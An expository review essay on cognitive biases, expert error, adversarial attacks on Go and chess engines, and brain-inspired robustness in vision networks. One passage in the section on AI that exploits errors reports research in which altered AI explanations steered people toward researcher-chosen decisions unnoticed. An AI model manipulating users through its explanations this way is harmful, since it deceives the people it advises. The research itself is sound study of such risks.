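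The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that we should judge a mental rule by how well it works in the environment where people normally use it, not by whether it obeys the laws of logic. Simple rules that ignore much of the available information can do better than complex ones when data are scarce. The starlings fit Gigerenzer's view, since comparing an outcome with what usually happens is a good way to notice improvement or decline.

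This account also fits the widening of categories. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not count jaywalking as assault when violent crime becomes rare. The same habit of comparison helps the shopper but would lead the officer into error. The account doesn't explain why completing the description of Program A removes the framing effect. And the fact that a rule is normally useful offers little protection against Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which created an environment where such a rule would fail.

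Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths emphasise that thinking takes time and effort. In their account, the best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting both, so some bias can be worth accepting. For example, people who have just heard a number often don't adjust their own estimate far enough from it. Stopping early makes sense if adjusting further would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

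This accounts well for the two money choices, where combining four options would have gained people only $10. It also partly explains the disease problem, because translating deaths into survivors cannot increase the expected number of lives saved. It is less convincing for the choice between surgery and radiation, because the treatments differ by 12 deaths per 100 patients over five years, and working out the survival figures takes a few seconds. It also does not easily explain why paying people failed to stop them from widening the category of blue, unless holding a standard steady is much harder than it seems.

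On these accounts, selective emulation is harder because the errors are connected to useful abilities. An AI that ignored everything a speaker implied by "200 people will be saved" would avoid one cause of framing effects but understand people less well. The remedy in the experiments was usually to present the problem differently, which doesn't require changing the mind that solves it.

### AI that exploits or reduces the errors

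AI systems increasingly advise people, so they can influence how people see a choice. *Position* (2025), a paper on decisions that people and AI make together, argues that tests of such systems should include human weaknesses as well as attacks on the model. It introduces an attack based on timing that exploits how people act in sequence. Other researchers have trained a model of how people combine an AI's recommendations with its explanations, then used it to alter the explanations. These moved people towards decisions the researchers had chosen, and people often noticed nothing unusual. Testing only the AI's accuracy would miss this kind of manipulation.

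An AI assistant could also reduce these errors by describing each option in terms of both deaths and survivors, combining related choices, or showing reviewers cases they had judged earlier. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman expected that people would need computational aids to combine complicated decisions such as investments. The assistant would have to be free of the same errors, and a language model trained on human text may not be. Its objective would also matter, since the greedy trustee and the fair trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' game learned from the same model of human investors.

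## Errors of experts outside familiar conditions

Years of training did not protect the physicians who chose between surgery and radiation from the framing effect. Training does prevent many other errors, however, so psychologists have asked what kind of experience makes a person's judgement reliable. Their answer is a fairly good guide to where experts fail.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

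Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein came to this question from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation calls up a stored memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only under two conditions:

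1. The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
2. The person has had long practice in that environment, with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had both reliable cues and feedback to learn from. They could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified cues that the medical literature had not yet described, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. A stock trader has no such cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early twentieth century often sensed that particular patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid,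 and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

The conditions imply that skill is tied to the circumstances in which someone acquired it, much as a network's accuracy is tied to its training data. Experts should fail when an event is too rare to learn from, when the rules change, or when a task only resembles their own. Kahneman and Klein call this last case fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Experts may also feel just as sure outside their competence, because confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together. Some experts notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision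 Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Even on routine cases, people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the researcher fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. An imitation of human behaviour can therefore be more accurate than the human because it leaves out random variation, although it would keep any consistent bias.

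### Rare and unexpected findings

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists would notice something they weren't looking for. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers faded a picture of a gorilla in and out over five images. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

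Radiologists don't need to find gorillas, and a program trained only to detect nodules wouldn't have reported the gorilla either. The gorilla was also dark, while nodules are bright, so ignoring dark shapes was a sensible way to do the task. This resembles the experiment in which people overlooked giant toothbrushes. But the same habit can be harmful when the unexpected object is a second disease. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on this problem in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was clinically important, such as a large breast mass.

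People also miss things they are looking for when those things are rare, like the guns and knives in the simulated baggage check. In a similar task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Targets are rarer still in some professions. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. A reader who missed 30% of these would overlook about one cancer per 1,000 women. Apart from false alarms, she would still be right about 99.9% of the women she screened, so she could easily believe she was doing well. Professional training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained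 radiologists and airport security officers, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

One likely cause is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, more practice at recognising tumours would not help much. A trained network does not have such lapses, so engineers would have no reason to copy this human weakness.

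Rare targets may be especially easy to miss when people search for a broad category. *How did I miss that?* modelled radiology in the laboratory by having people look both for specific objects they had memorised and for any member of certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. A radiologist does a similar task when looking for a named disease while watching for "anything else abnormal".

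### When the familiar answer is wrong

Familiarity can itself cause expert errors, even in chess. Chess seems to satisfy both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and they write that a chess master will not meet challenges that are "genuinely new". Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave strong players positions that they could win by either a well-known sequence or a shorter, less familiar one. Many players who saw the well-known solution missed the shorter one, although equally strong players could find it when the familiar solution was not available. The effect lowered their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

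In a related experiment, players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first one. They were unaware that their search was biased. The effect was weaker in stronger players, so expertise does not simply make people rigid.

Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer, sometimes with new names for the suits and sometimes with a different rule for who leads the next round. The new names caused the experts little trouble. The rule change hurt the experts more than the novices, at least at first, because the experts' strategies depended on the old rule. But the experts started from a higher level, so their larger drop doesn't mean they played worse than the novices. The players also knew that the rules had changed, whereas in a hospital or a cockpit, working out that the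 usual rules no longer apply may be the hardest part.

### Error rates in professional work

Laboratory tasks show how experts can fail but not how often they do. Measuring that requires cases with known answers. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes and one taken under controlled conditions, and the researchers knew whether both came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match on 0.1% of pairs from different fingers. They wrongly ruled out a match on 7.5% of pairs from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once.

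The low rate of false matches is impressive, especially as examiners seldom learn whether the prints in real cases truly matched. Training on prints of known origin may supply the feedback that casework lacks. The difference between the two error rates suggests that examiners are cautious about the error that could convict an innocent person. But the examiners knew they were being tested, and they could answer "inconclusive", which did not count as an error.

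Estimates for medicine are much less certain. Auerbach and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 2,428 patients at 29 American hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care, and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%. This figure can't be applied to patients in general, because the researchers chose cases that had gone badly. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) combined error rates for major diseases with the number of people who get them, and estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of roughly 600,000 to a million.

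A missed diagnosis often stays hidden because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another doctor or dies of something else. Reviewers who know how a case ended may think the signs were clearer than they were, and specialists often disagree about what the right diagnosis was. Planting test cases among real ones avoids some of these problems, but staff may behave differently if they suspect a test. The lack of reliable answers makes errors hard to count and also deprives experts of feedback. Experts may therefore learn least from experience in the professions where we know least about error rates.

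### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A Go program trains under ideal conditions by Kahneman and Klein's standards, because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and it plays far better than any human. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a way to beat it that worked in 97.3% of 1,000 games.

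The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its internal weights. At first it learned a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality. They blocked that trick and trained again, and the new adversary learned what they call the cyclic attack.

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

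The adversary is otherwise a very poor player. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it convincingly. So KataGo beats top professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. More search helps KataGo only a little. When it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

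People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since beaten several more leading Go programs in the same way.

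KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then hardly ever won, but a retrained version did. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program from a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional design. They then trained new adversaries against each:

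| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New attack | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | Lures KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Long ring | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ring around a very small group | 42% |
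| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 78% |

The defences meant that attacks took more computing power, and defending against any one fixed attack took little. But what the programs learned did not carry over to slightly different rings, although a person who understands the idea can handle all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach a position that exposes a mistake they all share. Clear feedback is therefore not enough if practice leaves out the situations that matter, and this should also be true for human experts.

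### Chess masters against an engine trained to beat people

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that humans may also have adversarial examples that are just harder to find. Developers can search for them in chess with a method similar to that of Dezfouli and colleagues, by training an engine against a network that imitates human players.

Several programmers did this for games at odds, in which the engine starts without some of its pieces. They worked independently of the Leela Chess Zero project but started from its engine and networks. Ordinary engines assume that the opponent will reply perfectly, so they play badly from a hopeless position. Lichess, the website where the odds versions play, explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random can't be exploited, but if the opponent always plays rock, paper wins more. The odds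 versions likewise choose moves that are likely to cause trouble for a human, even if a perfect opponent could refute them. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them, reports that letting them search deeper makes them worse. He explains that after a deeper search, the engine rates every move as hopeless and picks the one that would delay defeat longest against another engine.

*Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) reports that the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, lost a series of fast games 14–2 in 2025, although the engine began each one without a knight. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), Kaufman describes a prize for the first titled player to achieve a winning score when the engine gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Players had three minutes each, and later an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and at least nine international masters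 failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, winning 20–14.

A 2026 account describes a player rated about 2100 facing a chess engine that starts without its queen. With one minute each plus one second per move, he needed more than 50 games to win once. He could feel the engine attacking his weaknesses but could do little about it. After ten losses in a row, each one still seemed to him to come from a single silly mistake, and he compared the urge to play again to gambling.

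Extra time helps people much more than extra search helps KataGo. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2166, faced the chess engine Leela, which moved quickly and started without a rook. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Of 31 games at these odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela had done slightly better at the same odds in fast games against members of the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. Kaufman estimates that the longer games were worth about 600 rating points to the humans, and a player 600 points stronger would normally score about 97%. This estimate may be too high, because Leela tends to let weaker opponents draw. But other matches also suggest that extra time helps people. When Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster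 Liang, he lost six and drew four of ten fast games, but won one and drew three of four slower games, by the totals in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin then won a match at the slowest speed, though Kaufman thought it was close.

These defeats differ from KataGo's because the engine that beats chess masters is itself a superb player, while the program that beats KataGo loses to novices. Much of the chess result therefore comes from superior skill, and it's hard to say how much comes from weaknesses peculiar to people. KataGo also lost because it kept repeating one gross misjudgement, whereas the masters mostly lost through a series of errors in complicated positions. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%, by a standard computer measure.

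Online statistics may also overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that people who start winning tend to move on to harder odds, while losers keep playing, and that people play too fast because the engine does. On the other hand, the engine's training used a model of human players in general, and a version trained on one person's past games might do even better against that person.

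### How institutions limit the damage

In most professions, other people can catch an expert's mistakes, usually by reviewing the same case. If two radiologists each miss 30% of tumours and their errors are independent, together they miss only 9%. If the second misses half of the tumours that the first missed, together they miss 15%. Ulery and colleagues found that an independent second examination would have caught every false match in their study and most of the true matches that were wrongly rejected.

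Independence is hard to achieve when people work side by side. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Adding test cases may offer little to a clinic that already uses second readers, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not improve detection over double screening.

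Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the six methods that failed, although extra time helped a lot in chess. This is probably because a chess player can use the time to calculate, whereas someone whose mind has wandered looks at the picture for longer without seeing the target. Slowing down should therefore help most with problems that people can solve by reasoning, and only if they realise there is a problem.

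Checklists don't depend on staff realising that something is wrong, because staff go through every item regardless. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. The study compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists. Checklists also cover only the errors their designers foresaw.

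Disagreement between colleagues can reveal errors that nobody foresaw, but Kahneman and Klein point out that organisations gradually suppress doubts once they commit to a plan. They recommend Klein's "premortem", which makes criticism part of the task. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. In support, Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain, but this doesn't show that the resulting plans are better.

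An algorithm could check experts' judgments without tiring. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63 studies and less accurate in only 8. But Kahneman and Klein also warn that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so adding one may weaken the human check. Adding a second machine with the same blind spot doesn't help either. Several Go programs by different developers lost to the cyclic attack, so a second program used to check KataGo's position might well have rated the ring as safe too, while a weak human player could have seen the danger.

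## Vision models built or trained to resemble the brain

Copying the brain makes AI safer only if the AI gains more from human strengths than it loses from human failures. Researchers have tried four ways of making image networks more like human or animal vision: building in a model of an early visual area, training networks on recordings from neurons, imitating the eye's poor vision away from the centre of gaze, and training networks on people's judgements of which pictures are alike. Most of these researchers measure robustness, but few also check for human failures. Linsley and colleagues did check for one when they trained the tilt illusion out of γ-Net.

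### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the first layer of an ordinary image network with a fixed model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes its parts:

1. A bank of filters responds to stripes of particular angles and widths. The program picks the filters' properties at random from the ranges that neuroscientists have measured in real neurons.
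2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when light and dark bars fall in the right places. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in the bars.
3. Random noise imitates the variability of real neurons.

Training changes only the later layers. In an awake monkey, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count roughly equals its mean, so stronger responses are also noisier. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give VOneNet's formula for this. If z is a channel's output, the front end passes on

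z + ξ/a,

where ξ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance |az + b|. By default, a is 0.35 and b is 0.07. An output of 1 therefore gets noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9, and an output of 10 gets noise of about 5.4.

VOneNet has the largest gains in the NeuroAI roadmap's list of brain-inspired defences. Mineault and colleagues report that under a "high strength" attack on ImageNet photographs, its front end raised accuracy by 37.1% for ResNet-50, 36.4% for CORnet-S and 18.1% for AlexNet.

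According to Su and Kempe, VOneNet had compared well with adversarial training because the attacks were one sixteenth of the standard size. One sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is half of one brightness step. They retested VOneNet's front end at the full budget, on a small three-layer network, using AutoAttack and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes 20 small steps within that budget, each in the direction that raises the network's error fastest.

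| Network | Unaltered pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneNet without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters with VOneNet's noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelet filters with uniform noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarially trained network | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

A network's robustness should be judged by its accuracy under the most effective attack. PGD cut VOneNet's accuracy to 9.5%, although under AutoAttack alone VOneNet scored slightly higher than the adversarially trained network. Su and Kempe call VOneNet's robustness slight but genuine, since an ordinary network scores zero.

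The comparison also shows how hard it is to identify which feature of the brain provides the protection. The V1 filters alone and the noise alone did almost nothing against PGD. Together they helped, but wavelet filters helped more. Wavelet filters use a standard mathematical method, with no data from animals, to break a picture into patterns at several scales. They worked best with noise of constant size rather than noise that grew with the signal. So an engineer could get more robustness than VOneNet offered by copying less of the brain, although the wavelet network was much less accurate on unaltered pictures.

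These results come from one small network and tiny images, and may not hold for ImageNet. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* reduced the front end's field of view from 8 degrees to 2 for images smaller than ImageNet's.

Su and Kempe's figures show that VOneNet can answer the same picture differently on different occasions, as people do, although they were not looking for human failures. This inconsistency comes from the noise that VOneNet needs for its robustness, so removing the inconsistency would also remove the protection. The noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures from 64.4% to 58.7%. VOneNet is less likely to show the tilt illusion, because its front end has no connections between neighbouring groups of neurons like those that produce the illusion in γ-Net.

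### Defences that hide their weaknesses

Most white-box attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the network's error. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the term gradient masking for cases where the gradient doesn't help an attacker find adversarial examples. The examples still exist, and an attacker who searches differently may find them. A defence that works by masking therefore defeats particular attacks without making the network more robust.

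This happened to an early brain-inspired defence. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed training networks to operate in a saturated state, in which most units sit on the flat parts of their response curves, so a small change in a unit's input hardly changes its output. The paper noted that these networks, like the brain, had a few connections much stronger than the rest. They did better against a simple one-step attack than adversarially trained networks, although they were trained without adversarial examples.

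Rounding can make a gradient attack fail, because the attack multiplies slopes through the layers of the network to find which way to change the picture. For example, a unit with input z and output 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has a slope equal to its output times one minus its output. At z = 20, the slope is about two billionths, but a computer that keeps about seven significant figures rounds the output to exactly 1 and calculates a slope of 0. If the slopes round to zero, the attacker has no direction to follow, even though a moderate change to the picture might still change the answer.

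A month later, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) reported that attacks on the saturated networks had failed because of such numerical limits. The attacks succeeded once a simple method stabilised the gradient estimates.

Noise can also obscure the gradient, because a noisy network gives a different gradient each time. Su and Kempe dealt with this by averaging ten gradients at every step of their PGD attack. Researchers can also test the network with black-box attacks, which don't need its gradients. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the defence is probably masking the gradients, since the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.

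### Training on recorded neurons

Another method leaves the network's design alone and changes what it learns. The network learns to classify pictures as usual, but it also gets credit for responding to them as recorded neurons did. Mineault and colleagues list these gains over ordinary training:

| Recordings | Test pictures | Noise or attack | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Grey CIFAR-10 | Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 22.5% |
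| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Grey CIFAR-100 | Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 12.9% |
| 188 neurons in macaque IT | Same kind as in the recordings | PGD, L∞ 0.001 | 20.9% |
| 188 neurons in macaque IT | Same kind as in the recordings | PGD, L2 0.25 | 13.3% |
| 188 neurons in macaque IT | Photographs of a new kind | PGD, L∞ 0.002 | 11.1% |
| 188 neurons in macaque IT | Photographs of a new kind | PGD, L2 0.2 | 9.6% |
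| 458 neurons in macaque V1 | TinyImageNet-TC | None listed | 9.0% |

It is striking that 188 neurons, about one in 50,000 of those in IT, can have any effect. But the attacks were extremely weak. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their L∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked picture would normally round the change away. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is about 31 times larger.

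A more basic problem, according to Mineault and colleagues, is that most of these studies compared their networks with undefended ones. An undefended network has almost no resistance to attack, so nearly any defence looks good beside it. For safety, the relevant comparison is with adversarial training, the method developers would otherwise use. Mineault and colleagues also know of no theory that explains why the recordings help. The animals saw only unaltered pictures, so the recordings contain no direct information about how neurons respond to attacks.

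*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that the network trained on IT recordings behaved more like people as it became more robust. This comes close to testing whether the network inherited human failures, since a network can match people by sharing their mistakes as well as their correct answers. But an overall measure of similarity doesn't show how much of the match came from shared mistakes, or whether those included errors an engineer would want to leave out.

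### A student that copies a robust teacher

Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a network can become robust by copying a robust system's responses to unaltered examples. A robustified network took the place of the brain. This gave them a teacher that was known to be robust and could supply unlimited, noise-free data.

The researchers used MNIST-1D, an artificial version of the handwritten-digit task in which each example is a list of 40 numbers. They first trained a small three-layer teacher adversarially, then trained students of the same design. Some students learned only to give the teacher's answers, while others also learned to copy its representations through representational similarity analysis. For each layer of the teacher, the researchers calculated how similar its activity was for every pair of examples, and they trained the student to reproduce those similarities.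 The student had to respond in nearly the same way to two examples whenever the teacher did, but its individual units did not have to match the teacher's.

With the smallest training set and an attack budget of 0.16, the students' accuracy under attack was:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 45% |
| Teacher's answers and representations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

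Copying the representations gained 17 points, compared with 23 for adversarial training, without training the student on any attacked examples. This is good evidence that some robustness can pass from one system to another through responses to unaltered inputs, as premise 3 requires. But adding copied representations to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most about one point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that developers could get a similar improvement by roughly doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training.

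The researchers also ran the simulation on CIFAR-10 photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, since real recordings are noisy. The benefit shrank as the noise increased and eventually disappeared. The researchers suggest that a digital twin could help by learning from many noisy recordings and predicting the underlying response. However, a twin can have an artificial network's weaknesses, as McNeal and Ratan Murty found with models of human brain scans.

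Real brains would also be harder to copy for other reasons. The student had the same design as its teacher and could copy all three of the teacher's layers, whereas electrodes record only a tiny sample of an animal's neurons. The simulation also assumes that the brain's robustness is present in the activity that the student copies, and Guo and colleagues' recordings from IT make that doubtful.

The researchers could easily have used the simulation to study inherited failures, by comparing the students' mistakes with the teacher's and checking whether students that copied the teacher's representations shared more of them, but they report only accuracy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow", and place more hope in understanding the principles behind the brain's robustness. They recommend recording how neurons respond to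 adversarial images and testing the resulting networks against the best existing defences.

### Imitating peripheral vision

People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, where light falls on a small part of the retina called the fovea. *Foveation* (Pramod and Deza, 2026) reviews several ways of giving machines a similar view. The simplest blurs a picture increasingly towards its edges. Another warps the picture so that the centre takes up more space. A third scrambles the outer parts but preserves the overall texture of each patch, with larger patches further out. This imitates crowding, which makes it hard to identify an object seen out of the corner of the eye when other objects surround it.

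The effects on robustness vary with the task. Pramod and Deza describe one study in which foveated systems were more robust to distorted pictures when classifying scenes, and another in which a foveated transformer withstood attacks better than an ordinary one. Training networks on pictures with simulated crowding helped them detect objects but not classify them, and these networks were more robust to geometric distortions than to noise. The review gives few figures or attack sizes, so it is hard to tell how these gains compare with those from adversarial training.

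Imitating the eye may also be unnecessary. In 2017, Cheung and colleagues let a network rearrange the points at which it sampled a picture. The network learned to sample the centre finely and the surround coarsely, and it recognised objects better under varied viewing conditions than a network with evenly spaced points. The advantage disappeared when the evenly spaced network trained on pictures at several resolutions, so an engineer could get this benefit by changing the training data.

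Engineers sometimes copy a human failure on purpose. One such failure is crowding, which stops people from identifying things they could easily name if they looked straight at them. People reduce the harm by moving their eyes, but a machine that copied crowding and kept a fixed gaze could not. Some of the systems in the review do move their gaze. Pramod and Deza recommend identifying the tasks in which foveated vision helps, rather than reproducing the eye for its own sake.

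### Similarity judgements and the 118-model study

The fourth method trains models on people's judgements of which pictures are alike. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a lorry might pick the lorry as the odd one out, and training would then bring the model's representations of the cat and the dog closer together. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that such training made models better at predicting brain activity without harming their performance on other tasks. The training could also pass on human misconceptions, such as the belief that whales are more like sharks than like cows.

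In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether more human-like vision models are harder to attack. They evaluated 118 models from Brain-Score on 106 benchmarks of three kinds: how well a model predicts recordings from the visual cortex, how closely its answers match people's, and how well it does on engineering tests such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They then ran AutoAttack on each model with perturbation limits of a quarter, a half and one brightness step.

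Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, a correlation of about 0.36. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and the relationship was statistically significant only at the smallest attack budget. Engineering tests explained up to 27%, so engineering scores are a better guide to which of these models is more robust than resemblance to a brain or a person.

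Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors than the averages. The best ones mostly measured how well a model predicted V1 and V2 responses to textures, or whether it classified an object by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations, one for each benchmark at each budget. Even if none of the relationships were real, about 16 would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the strongest correlations need checking on new models.

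At the two larger budgets, on many behavioural benchmarks, models that answered more like people tended to be less robust to attack. These benchmarks score a model on how well it matches human responses, right or wrong. Hoak and colleagues did not separate matches on correct answers from matches on errors, which might have shown whether human errors accompany vulnerability.

The study left out all seven VOneNet models because AutoAttack would not run on them. Hoak and colleagues attribute this to altered or masked gradients, and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how robust these models are. This is reasonable, but AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't prove it. Su and Kempe did get results for VOneNet from the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, and their PGD figure is better evidence that the early claims were too high. Without the VOneNets, which were the models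 most deliberately based on V1, the study mainly covers models that resemble the brain for other reasons.

Researchers can also test the reverse, whether robust networks are more like brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* does this for pairs of categories such as cars and boats. For each picture, it calculates how strongly the activity of a monkey's neurons favours "car" over "boat", does the same for a network's units, and measures the correlation between the two across pictures. The average correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys, 0.29 between a monkey and an ordinary network, and 0.27 between a monkey and a network made robust by adversarial training. The robust networks had a correlation of 0.69 with one another. Adversarial training thus seems to lead networks towards a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. Among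 the ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less like the monkeys.

The paper also identifies a problem with error consistency (κ), the measure that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare people's mistakes with networks'. If the accuracies of two systems differ by d, κ can be at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), however much their errors overlap. With a difference of 30 percentage points, the limit is about 0.45. A low κ may therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy, which makes κ an unreliable test for inherited failures unless the model and the people are about equally accurate.

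### Images made to divide robust models

Experimenters optimise a controversial image so that two models disagree about it. On the controversial images that Reznik and colleagues made, four robustified models predicted people's choices at about chance, while the majority choice of other people predicted them correctly about 86% of the time.

To make each image, the researchers searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture x that maximised a sum such as

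log p₁(lion | x) + log p₂(race car | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models assign. Each logarithm is zero or less, so the sum approaches zero only when both models are nearly certain of their different answers. The search tried groups of candidates, kept refining the best ones and needed no gradients, so masked gradients could not have protected the models. The researchers ran it 2,688 times and, for each combination of models and categories, kept the three images that divided the models most sharply.

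The models did no better when the human answer was clear. On images that all ten viewers classified the same way, average agreement with the models ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. When participants said they were certain, average agreement ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, while other people's majority view was right at least 92.6% of the time.

The design forced the four models' scores to average 50%, but individual scores could still have been far from 50%. If one model had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged 38%. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's predictions, and that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No model scored close to that with real people, although the two convolutional models weakly matched people when the analysis took confidence into account.

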